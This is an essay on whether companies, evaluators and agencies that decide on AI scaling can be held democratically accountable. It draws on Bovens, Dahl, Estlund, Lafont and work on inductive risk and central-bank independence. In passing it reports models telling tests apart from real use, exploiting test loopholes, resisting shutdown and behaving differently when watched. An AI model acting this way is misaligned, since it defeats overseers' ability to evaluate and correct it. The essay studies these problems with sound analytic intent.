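# Democratic accountability of the technical bodies that decide whether AI scaling proceeds

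## What is being decided and what accountability requires

AI scaling means making AI systems more capable by giving them more computing power, data and training. A scaling decision is any decision to train, continue training, use internally or release a system more capable than existing ones. The officers of a few companies make most of these decisions today. Outside evaluators test some of the systems first, and the US government has begun to intervene before release. Hardly any of the people involved hold elected office, yet the worst harms that researchers fear would affect whole populations. The question of democratic accountability is whether these people can legitimately make such decisions, and what legislatures, courts and the public could add.

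### Scaling, and why a decision may be final

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers inside it, until it predicts text and other data well. More computing power at this stage still improves models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gains increasingly come from work after this initial training. One such technique lets the model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

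This complicates oversight, because a model does not become more capable at one identifiable moment. A company can finish a training run, refine the model for months, put it to work on its own code and only then sell it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a proposal for controlling the most advanced AI, call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want records to cover the earlier ones too, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the remedy.)

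Some of these steps are easy to undo. A company can delete a model that nobody outside has seen. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot delete those copies. Harm can also outlast the model that caused it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

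The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. But in July 2026 the news outlet Rudaw reported that scientists who advise the United Nations had found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control. It said they also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. No scaling decision has yet led to such a catastrophe, so the case for treating some of these decisions as final rests on what could happen.

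Financial commitments also make reversal harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments can still stop, but each new contract makes stopping more expensive.

Most people affected by the decision whether to scale AI have no part in making it. AI use is very uneven. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts the share at probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An engineered disease would also threaten people who have never used AI. Even without a disaster, AI can "leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind", as Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a 2026 United Nations statement. A voter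 in Nairobi cannot vote for the US Congress and has no seat on a Californian company's board, so even a decision by Congress would be democratic for only some of the people it affects.

### Three questions inside one decision

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its safety team estimates a one in ten thousand chance that release will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within a year. (The figure is invented, and no current test could support one so precise.) The officers who must now decide face three questions:

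- What do the tests show? That is, is one in ten thousand about right?
- How much risk is acceptable? The chance may or may not be worth taking for the benefits the model would bring.
- Who bears the risk? Shareholders would collect the revenue and patients might get new medicines sooner, while the victims of an attack might have received neither.

Only the question about the tests is mainly technical, and even its answers are weak. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An honest safety team would therefore report a wide range rather than a single number.

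Some expert bodies deliberately stop short of prescribing policy. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The *International AI Safety Report* likewise makes no specific policy recommendations.

How much risk to accept is a value judgement that better measurement does not settle. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, and he has stayed at the company. Someone else could accept the same figure and conclude that all such work should stop.

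Thresholds can hide this judgement. Somebody has to choose the capability level above which a company promises not to release a model without certain safeguards, even though the promise looks like engineering. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that, in their own proposals, a threshold set too low disrupts safe work, one set too high allows dangerous work, and a written rule only moves the discretion to whoever defines and verifies the trigger.

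Experts also cannot keep their own question entirely free of values. A tester who stops after two weeks has decided that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. Policymakers face the same problem on a larger scale, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

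Who bears the risk is a separate question from how large the risk is, because a risk that is acceptable in total can still fall on the wrong people. A surgeon may run a ten per cent risk with a patient who has agreed to it, but may not impose the same risk on the people in the waiting room.

### Who might decide

Several kinds of decider could answer these questions, separately or together:

- Company officers know the system best, and they also gain most from going ahead.
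- Evaluators, the outside assessors who test models, can examine a system and warn about it, but at most companies they cannot stop anything.
- Executive agencies, such as the US Commerce Department, can give a judgement legal force, and they work under leaders whom politicians appoint.
- Legislatures can write the rules, control agencies' money and summon people to explain themselves, though few legislators have the time or training to judge a particular model.
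- The public can decide by voting, or can advise through a citizens' assembly, in which people picked by lot to mirror the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.
- Courts can carry out judicial review, which means checking whether a public body acted within the law and gave adequate reasons.

Company officers, evaluators and agencies are technical bodies when they make a scaling decision or settle it in practice, because their members are chosen for expertise rather than elected. Technocratic delegation means giving a public decision to such a body, with limited day-to-day political control. It is doubtful that anyone delegated this decision to company officers, who had the power to make it because they built the systems.

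### What accountability requires

People often use "accountable" simply to praise someone as open and responsible. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call someone to account. A conscientious chief executive may have the virtue without being subject to any such arrangement.

The standard definition of the mechanism comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, where the forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Three conditions have to hold:

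- Information: the actor is obliged to tell the forum what it did, and to explain and justify it.
- Debate: the forum can question the actor and challenge the answers.
- Judgement with consequences: the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer for it.

The consequences can be legal penalties, but a forced resignation, ruinous publicity or a veto also counts. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it. For Bovens the possibility of a consequence is enough, even if nobody ever imposes one. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is merely supplying information.

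*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses Clause 61 of the 1215 Magna Carta as an example of accountability. The clause had England's barons elect twenty-five of their number to see that the king kept his promises. Any four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king or his chief justice and demand redress, backed by the barons' armies. This made the king accountable, but it was hardly democratic, because the twenty-five answered to other barons.

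Democratic accountability also requires the forum itself to answer to the public. In a parliamentary system, Bovens traces this link from voters to representatives, then to ministers and then to officials. A company's board can be a real forum because it can question and dismiss a chief executive, but it usually answers to shareholders.

Accountability is harder in large organisations because many people contribute to each decision, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named owner of every consequential AI decision, partly so that responsibility is not spread across a committee.

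*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI as an example of accountability that works. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and publishes summaries of its decisions. Manufacturers have reporting duties, advisory committees discuss the devices, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. Rost rates accountability there as "strong", though this is one analyst's judgement. Most of those devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. With frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, Rost sees the information condition itself weakening, because even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

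Transparency is only a part of accountability. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain publish their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents act on the detailed reports, although head teachers increasingly feel that they must explain themselves. But reading a report does not allow parents to summon the head teacher or impose consequences. Much the same is true for people who read an AI company's long safety document.

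Prior authorization, permission that someone must get before acting, also differs from accountability in Bovens's sense, which looks back at conduct. A council that can refuse a homeowner a building permit for an extra storey controls the work, but the homeowner is not answering for anything already done. The council's permit office may itself be unaccountable if it can refuse without giving reasons and nobody can appeal.

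The two can overlap, and for irreversible decisions they probably have to, because a forum that meets after a catastrophe can punish those responsible but cannot repair the damage. Bovens notes that parliamentary committees sometimes make ministers justify their positions before they leave for negotiations in Brussels, when they can still change course. He cites Denmark's committee on European affairs as a very active one. For AI scaling, a developer would similarly have to explain its plans to a forum with a veto before taking an irreversible step.

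### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right to decide for others. In the version Rost adopts, a decision is legitimate only if its makers can justify it with reasons that the people it binds can understand and could reasonably accept. Survey researchers use the same word for people's belief that a body has the right to decide for others.

A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A properly constituted court, for example, may be widely despised. The two kinds require different evidence, since a poll can show what people believe about a body's authority but not whether they are correct. Accountability may support both kinds without guaranteeing either. Whether expertise alone could give someone the right to decide is a question for political philosophy.

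### Speed, insulation and public trust

Speed matters because a correct decision can arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. A simple measure of speed is the time from the first warning sign to a binding decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing two times for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to finish a review specified in advance. They worry about "review debt", where a company trains the next model before anyone has dealt with the open findings on the last one, but they do not claim that review must be faster than building. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised activity in May but grasped its wider significance only in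 July.

If companies need approval to release a model, a slow body delays the model's benefits, but if they may release it unless someone stops them, a slow body allows dangerous models to be released before it acts.

Insulation means protecting a decider from pressure by politicians, companies or voters, for example through fixed terms or its own budget. Researchers can measure it on paper by scoring the law or contract on who appoints the decider, who can dismiss it and who funds it. They can then check whether the protection holds in practice, for instance by counting how many agency heads left before their terms ended. NASA requires separate people, with separate managers and a separate budget, to check software that astronauts' lives depend on. Researchers have to specify which source of pressure a score covers, since an agency may be safe from companies but entirely exposed to a president.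 A body with a good score may still fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and years of concerns about Credit Suisse, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Insulation also conflicts with accountability, because consequences are a form of pressure. A body that cannot face consequences fails Bovens's third condition. A common compromise protects officials from dismissal over a single unpopular decision but still requires them to explain their decisions to a legislature or a court.

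Public trust is the easiest of the yardsticks to ask about and perhaps the hardest to interpret. Researchers can ask people whom they would trust to make a scaling decision, or run experiments that vary who makes the same decision. The answers are only partial evidence of whether people believe a decider is legitimate, because someone may trust a company's engineers to judge a risk and still deny that the company has any right to impose it. Trust can also be misplaced, so a trusted body is not necessarily competent.

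### The position in December 2026

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, combines voluntary promises with government control. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. These pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Meanwhile the government has been running a system of prior authorization without public reasons, under a framework it had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump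 Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls this licensing in practice. Congress has three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none is law. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would allow emergency halting orders almost at once but delay most of its other measures for 18 months.

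## Arguments from political philosophy on whether experts may decide

Plato argued that the wise should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship, government by a small elite whose members hold power because they know more than other people and care more about the common good. He tested the idea on nuclear weapons in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile drawn from the book, he argued that probably no other field of policy offers as strong a case for guardianship, because few are so complex and none could harm so many people. Advanced AI may now be another such field.

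### The case for guardianship

Some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at recognizing the better ones. Patients do not vote on how a surgeon should operate. Deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon takes at least as much skill, and a mistake could kill far more people. It therefore seems odd to require expertise of surgeons but not of whoever controls the model.

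Voters have little reason to acquire that expertise. In a large electorate one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter who studies an issue for weeks gives up far more than the vote is likely to achieve. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, points out that this is true even for voters who care only about other people.

Elected politicians have more time to learn, but they also want to be re-elected. *Depoliticizing Democracy*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004), gives the example of Michael Dukakis, who had kept criminal sentences comparatively light as governor of Massachusetts and ran for US president in 1988. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to a horrific crime by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but Pettit thinks the case arguably cost Dukakis the initiative in the election.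 One vivid AI accident could similarly push politicians to ban something useful while they neglect a worse danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Aristotle objected to Plato's rule by guardians that even the wisest person would usually decide better together with others. The philosopher David Estlund notes that guardians could meet this objection by letting everyone join the discussion and then voting alone. Estlund rejects rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls epistocracy, but in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) he assumes for the sake of argument that some people do know better, on moral as well as technical questions, and that they would act on what they know.

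The need for secrecy is another argument for letting experts decide, and it is specific to dangerous technology. A full public account of how a model helps someone build a weapon would help others build one, so some of the evidence has to stay with a small group.

Brutal regimes have often claimed to be guardians, but Dahl did not think this refuted the idea of guardianship. Democratic ideas would also look bad if people judged them by every government that has claimed to follow them.

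### Dahl's reply

Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify such people, train them, or remove the ones who turn out badly.

Nuclear policy raised moral questions that physicists and generals had no special training to answer, such as whether it is right to risk a nuclear war in order to prevent one, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Another was whether the United States should destroy Soviet cities after a Soviet attack on its own, when doing so would save nobody. The US Catholic bishops condemned such retaliation in a 1983 pastoral letter. Dahl noted that even the letter's harshest critics accepted that these decisions require moral judgement. He saw no reason to think that the small circle of nuclear policymakers was unusually good at it, and he suspected that their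 specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

He also thought experts' technical knowledge was narrower than it looked, because they rely on assumptions about the world that no experiment has tested. When the United States decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics warned that the Soviet Union would follow. It did, which made arms control harder. In 1982 the American air defence warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. An officer once in charge of the "football", the case containing the president's nuclear launch messages, recalled that as far as he knew no president from Johnson to Carter had received an update on its constantly changing contents.

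These cases show that experts make serious mistakes, but Dahl did not show that voters or politicians would have made fewer. The football story counts partly against politicians, since the presidents did not know what was in the briefcase.

Dahl's argument about power is stronger. A democracy that lets officials manage its warheads has delegated authority that it can take back, whereas under guardianship the people give up authority permanently and can regain it only by revolution. Dahl therefore did not object in principle to expert agencies under political control, although he thought abuse of delegated authority was a serious problem.

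Delegating an irreversible decision has much the same effect as giving up authority over it. A legislature can withdraw an agency's power to approve AI models, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied its weights.

Irreversibility also weakens Dahl's argument that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes. This may be a good reason to let voters decide on taxes, but a population cannot learn much from a catastrophe that kills it. His appeal to prudence is less affected. Dahl considered an imperfect democracy a misfortune and an imperfect authoritarian government an abomination, and he noted that undemocratic leaders had committed the worst blunders of his century. If more capable AI makes its controllers harder to remove, that is another reason to avoid creating guardians.

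### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

An expert ruler who was right about everything would still need some further reason why other people should obey. Estlund calls treating expertise as reason enough the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 online debate, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound). In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund adds that most people never consented to the government that rules them. The people whom an AI release might harm have not agreed to it either, and the skill of the company's engineers does not change that.

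Caplan argues in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a far better reason for bossing people about than "because there are more of us". Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people about too, and that some bosses are legitimate. His test is whether people could accept the justification for someone's power, leaving aside those whose objections are crazy or vicious, though a mistaken objection can still count.

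*Why Not Epistocracy?* applies this test to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people govern well, but educated people might also share a trait that cancels the benefit, such as racial prejudice. Even if the state adjusted the group to match the population in race, class and gender, a reasonable person could still suspect a bias that nobody had thought to measure. He argues that this suspicion is enough to defeat the scheme. A citizen might likewise accept that AI evaluators understand the models better than anyone else, and still wonder whether people who choose that career are unusually relaxed about the risks or unusually frightened of them.

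The philosopher Mulligan argues that objections of this kind would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Estlund does not try to prove that everyone must have equal power, and he says he may not want to reject the greater power of judges and appointed officials. So his argument defeats the claim that expertise alone confers authority, but leaves open whether a legislature may give authority to experts.

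Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that following an expert helps only if people can tell who the experts are, and that in a divided society different citizens would have reason to follow different experts. This problem is severe for AI, where leading researchers disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe.

Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy by arguing only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. His model is the criminal jury. If jurors ignore the evidence, or convict a man because he is Muslim, Brennan says the state should not enforce the verdict, even if the man is guilty and the same jurors decided every other case well. Governments, like juries, impose decisions that can ruin lives, and voters choose who governs, so he concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they may vote, perhaps by passing an exam.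 He concedes that restricting the vote is also unjust, because no exam would satisfy every reasonable person, but he thinks it less unjust than letting everyone vote. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* replies that he has not shown today's voters to be incompetent enough to exclude, and that his remedy suffers from the injustices he finds in democracy.

Although Brennan is a critic of democracy, his principle is also hard on companies. It applies to anyone with political power over others, and to each decision separately, so a skilled official who approved a model after a rushed review would breach it. Courts also remove biased jurors, and a company officer whose wealth depends on a release has a stake in it that no court would accept in a juror. Brennan was writing about governments, which can force people to obey. But he defends the principle partly because exposing people to undue risk is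 unjust, and a company can do that without the power to force anyone to obey.

### Whether many people judge better than a few

Brennan and Plato both assume that a select group would decide better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes this in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that open discussion followed by majority voting tends to produce better decisions than rule by a few, because a large group brings more ways of looking at a problem.

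She relies partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which each problem solver searches for better solutions in a particular way. The best individuals tend to search in similar ways and therefore get stuck in the same places. A random group can do better, because when one member is stuck another can often make progress. The result holds only if the problem is hard, every solver has some ability, and all of them agree on which solutions are better.

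Voting can also help because a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three will then be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Brennan says that most democratic theorists now doubt that such models describe real elections.

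For AI, independence is the weakest assumption, because any group that judges a new model, whether of experts or ordinary citizens, will depend largely on the same tests, and adding members will not correct an error in those tests. Landemore's argument is still a good reason to widen expert panels, since a detective or a nurse may think of a misuse that no engineer would. It is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept, because members may not agree on what a better answer is. Her later proposals to give lawmaking power to assemblies chosen by lot need separate evidence.

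### Deferring without giving up control

However broad the panel, most people will have to take its word about the technical evidence. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont distinguishes deference that is compatible with self-government from blind deference. People defer blindly, in her sense, when they have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose what they would choose themselves after thinking it through with the relevant information. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can therefore defer to an evaluator without doing so blindly, if they know how much risk the evaluator accepts and would accept the same.

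A citizen's belief that a panel is more likely to be correct does not make it democratic for her to defer to it, because its members may be well informed and still have values opposed to hers. Her agreement to obey is not enough either. Lafont points out that citizens who hand every decision to a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they can change their minds later. She applies the same standard to citizens' assemblies. If an assembly splits 60 to 40, an outsider has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

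By this standard, an AI evaluator that announces only that a model has "passed" asks for blind deference. People would also need to know what level of danger would have made the model fail.

Lafont also thinks that citizens must be able to challenge decisions that affect their basic rights, in court if necessary. The philosopher Robert Goodin suggested that this is little consolation to someone who loses the case. She replied that the loser at least receives a reasoned judgement and can use it to reopen the debate. Her reply works well for most laws but is weak for an AI release that nobody can undo.

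Pettit makes the power to challenge decisions central to democracy. Adapting Clemenceau's remark that war is too important to leave to the generals, he says democracy is too important to leave to the politicians. He wants some decisions made at arm's length from elected representatives, as when a commission draws electoral boundaries or a central bank sets interest rates. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed detailed conditions for delegating decisions in this way.

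Pettit argues that elections help bring forward policies that people want, but can also let through policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected few. To catch these, people need a power like that of newspaper editors, who can reject an article or demand changes. Writers anticipate an editor's objections, so the power has an effect even when the editor never uses it. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, adds that few people would call a country democratic if it had faultless elections but no real opposition or independent courts.

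A usable test for scaling decisions is therefore whether people can challenge them, with some chance of success, before someone independent of the decider. In the United States in 2026 people mostly could not, because they could hardly contest reasons that the government had not published. When a company decides alone, outsiders usually have no forum for a challenge until somebody has been harmed.

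Pettit also wants governments to put proposals out for public comment before acting, partly to reduce later disputes, and an irreversible release needs this kind of early challenge. People who lose from caution should also have the right to object. A patient waiting for a treatment that a model might help to find has as good a claim to contest a delay as a laboratory's neighbour has to contest a release. Hearing objections takes time, and a company's rivals could object just to slow it down, so the process would need deadlines.

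### When people agree on the facts and still disagree

Suppose a government can make a company wait a year before it releases a model. Waiting would cut the chance of a catastrophe from p₀ to p₁. Let C be the cost of waiting, such as delayed medicines, and let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens. On average, waiting avoids a loss of (p₀ − p₁) × L, so it is worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C, which is the same as L/C > 1/(p₀ − p₁).

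If waiting cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, waiting is right only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Two panels that accept these percentages and every other fact will reach opposite decisions if one thinks the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the delay and the other thinks 500 times. Further tests of the model can bring them to agree only by changing the percentages.

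The percentages do matter, though, as the same two panels show at other levels of risk:

| Chance if released now | Chance after waiting | L/C needed to justify waiting | Panel with a ratio of 50 | Panel with a ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 | Wait | Wait |
| 2% | 1% | 100 | Release | Wait |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,000 | Release | Release |

Better evidence can end a disagreement about values if it shows the risk to be very high or very low. The decision depends on whose ratio counts only in the middle row. A regulator could therefore find out roughly what range of ratios the public holds before paying for more precise tests.

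The formula assumes that only the average loss matters, which many people would dispute. Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so the formula rates them equally, but a reasonable person could prefer either.

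Most people in the experiments chose the certain programme when they read this description, but most chose the gamble when a logically identical description used other words. Sophisticated respondents were as inconsistent as naive ones. Dahl used this finding to argue against rule by guardians, since experts were no more consistent than anyone else. It is also a problem for anyone who wants the public to supply the ratio. If the answer changes with the wording, officials can get the ratio they want by choosing the words. Officials would at least have to ask in several ways and show people where their answers conflict.

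### Values inside the probabilities

The example suggests that experts should estimate the probabilities and the public, or its representatives, should choose the ratio. This rule is attractive, but the two jobs overlap. Experts have to help with C, because it depends on a forecast of how many patients a delay would harm. The probabilities also depend on value judgements, which is a harder problem.

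Richard Rudner's classic argument, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), is that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough, and Rudner argues that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

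Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods and decide what to record as data. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Douglas reports in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that one of these re-examinations, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Counting a doubtful slide as cancer risks needless regulation, while counting it as healthy risks exposing people to poison, and examining the slide does not settle which mistake is worse.

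An AI evaluator has the same problem. Suppose that testers read 1,000 answers from a model about dangerous diseases. Five clearly give useful help to an attacker, and fifteen more are borderline. The testers can report a failure rate of 0.5% or 2%, depending on how they treat the borderline answers. If the estimated benefit of waiting rises in proportion, and is one percentage point on the stricter count, it is only a quarter of a point on the more lenient one. The ratio needed to justify waiting then moves from 100 to 400. A public with a ratio of 200 would wait on one count and release on the other, so the testers would have made the decision without ever mentioning values. (These figures are invented.)

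Testers should report both counts and leave the choice to others, which removes much of the difficulty. But Rudner argued that announcing a probability, or a range, means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which again requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Douglas argues that uncertainty estimates move this judgement to the estimates themselves and make it harder to see.

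Philosophers still dispute how far this argument holds. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but that scientists who advise governments still cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. Brian MacGillivray has rejected the argument as applied to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of it, but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve.

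Some value judgement may always remain, but it need not be large. Testers can give the borderline answers to cleared outside reviewers, who can count them differently and see whether the decision changes. The body that chooses the ratio can also tell testers in advance which mistake to avoid more carefully. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to miss few heart attacks, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to convict few innocent ones.

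Experts would keep some judgement, and Douglas thinks they should, because outsiders who took over all the ethical thinking in research would do more harm than good. But *The Rightful Place of Science* (Douglas, 2021) also says that giving scientific experts legislative authority without accountability would be devastating for democracies. The division of labour therefore works best as a rule about who has the final say on each question, with each side able to challenge the other's work.

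### Whose losses count

The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people everywhere but only that state's citizens have a say. Congress is in the same position with AI, since its decisions would also affect people who have no vote in US elections.

Whether a country counts foreigners' losses can change whether it should release an AI model. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people counts only its own losses and judges that a catastrophe would be 40 times as bad as a delay. If waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the country should release the model. But if the catastrophe would hit every country equally hard and the delay would harm only this country, counting everyone makes the loss from catastrophe 25 times larger and leaves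 the loss from delay unchanged. The catastrophe is then 1,000 times as bad as the delay, and the country should wait. If the delay would also deprive foreigners of their share of new medicines, the loss from delay grows too and the ratio may return to 40, so including foreigners does not always favour caution.

Lafont separates two principles that people often treat as rivals. Justice requires fair rules for dealing with everyone whom our actions unavoidably affect, and democracy requires that everyone subject to the rules can see themselves as an author of them. A farmer in Kenya is not subject to an American licensing law, but he could die if it fails. On Lafont's view, he is therefore owed fair treatment under some wider set of rules, and everyone subject to those rules should have a say in them. She believes this eventually requires democratic participation on a global scale, which does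 not exist. Letting foreigners object at hearings before a release would be a more modest step, and much easier to arrange than a vote in another country's elections.

Future people cannot object at hearings. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Anyone who accepts this will count human extinction as so great a loss that even a tiny reduction in its probability could justify a long delay. But future people may also lose from the delay, if AI would have protected them from some other catastrophe, which counts against delaying.

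Somebody alive today would have to weigh these claims on behalf of future generations. That person would be close to one of Dahl's guardians, because future generations could never dismiss a bad trustee. Living voters could dismiss one, but they may prefer a trustee who favours the living.

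## Studies of delegation to independent agencies

Dahl did not object in principle to expert agencies, as long as elected politicians could take their powers back. Many governments have created such agencies, and economists have studied central banks, which set interest rates, more closely than most others. Politicians write the law that governs an independent central bank and can change it, but they cannot direct the bank's day-to-day decisions.

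### Why a government might tie its own hands

Time inconsistency is a stronger reason than expertise for making an agency independent, since experts can simply advise politicians. Economists use the term for cases where the plan for next year that is best today may no longer be best when next year arrives, and people who see this coming will act on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that chooses the best policy at every moment can therefore end up worse off than one that has bound itself to a rule.

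The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains the idea with houses on a floodplain. Suppose a government announces that it will never pay for flood relief there. If people believe this, nobody builds and nobody needs relief. But the government will find it hard to refuse help to families who already live there, so people expect relief and build. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society where everybody has the same tastes, so it does not depend on greedy politicians.

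Employers and workers agree on wages partly by guessing how fast prices will rise. If the government then lets prices rise faster than they guessed, workers become cheaper to employ and firms hire more of them, which helps the government just before an election. Workers learn to expect this and ask for more pay in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

Robert Barro and David Gordon put this into a simple model in 1983. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. The government tries to make this cost as small as possible:

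(a/2) × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)

Here a measures how much the government dislikes inflation, and b how much it gains from surprise inflation. Once people have formed their inflation expectation, πᵉ, the government's best choice is π = b/a. People can work this out, so they expect b/a and there is no surprise. If b is 10 and a is 2, the country has 5% inflation but no more jobs than it would have if the government could bind itself to zero inflation.

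Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 10, inflation in the example falls to 1%. But such a banker does too little to protect jobs after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

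AI has a similar problem. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that lacks certain safeguards, and a developer must decide before training whether to pay for them. The gains might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Developer's gain | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model released with safeguards | 6 | 8 |
| Model released without safeguards | 10 | 3 |
| Model without safeguards blocked | −4 | 0 |

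A developer that believes the government will enforce its announced ban on models without safeguards pays for the safeguards, because its payoff is 6 with them and −4 if its model is banned. But once a model without safeguards exists, the public gains 3 from its release and nothing from a ban, so even a well-meaning government allows the release. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards, and the public gets 3 instead of 8. An approaching election makes allowing the release more tempting, because voters get the new product at once and any harm probably comes later. A rival's launch does too, because ministers worry about losing the market.

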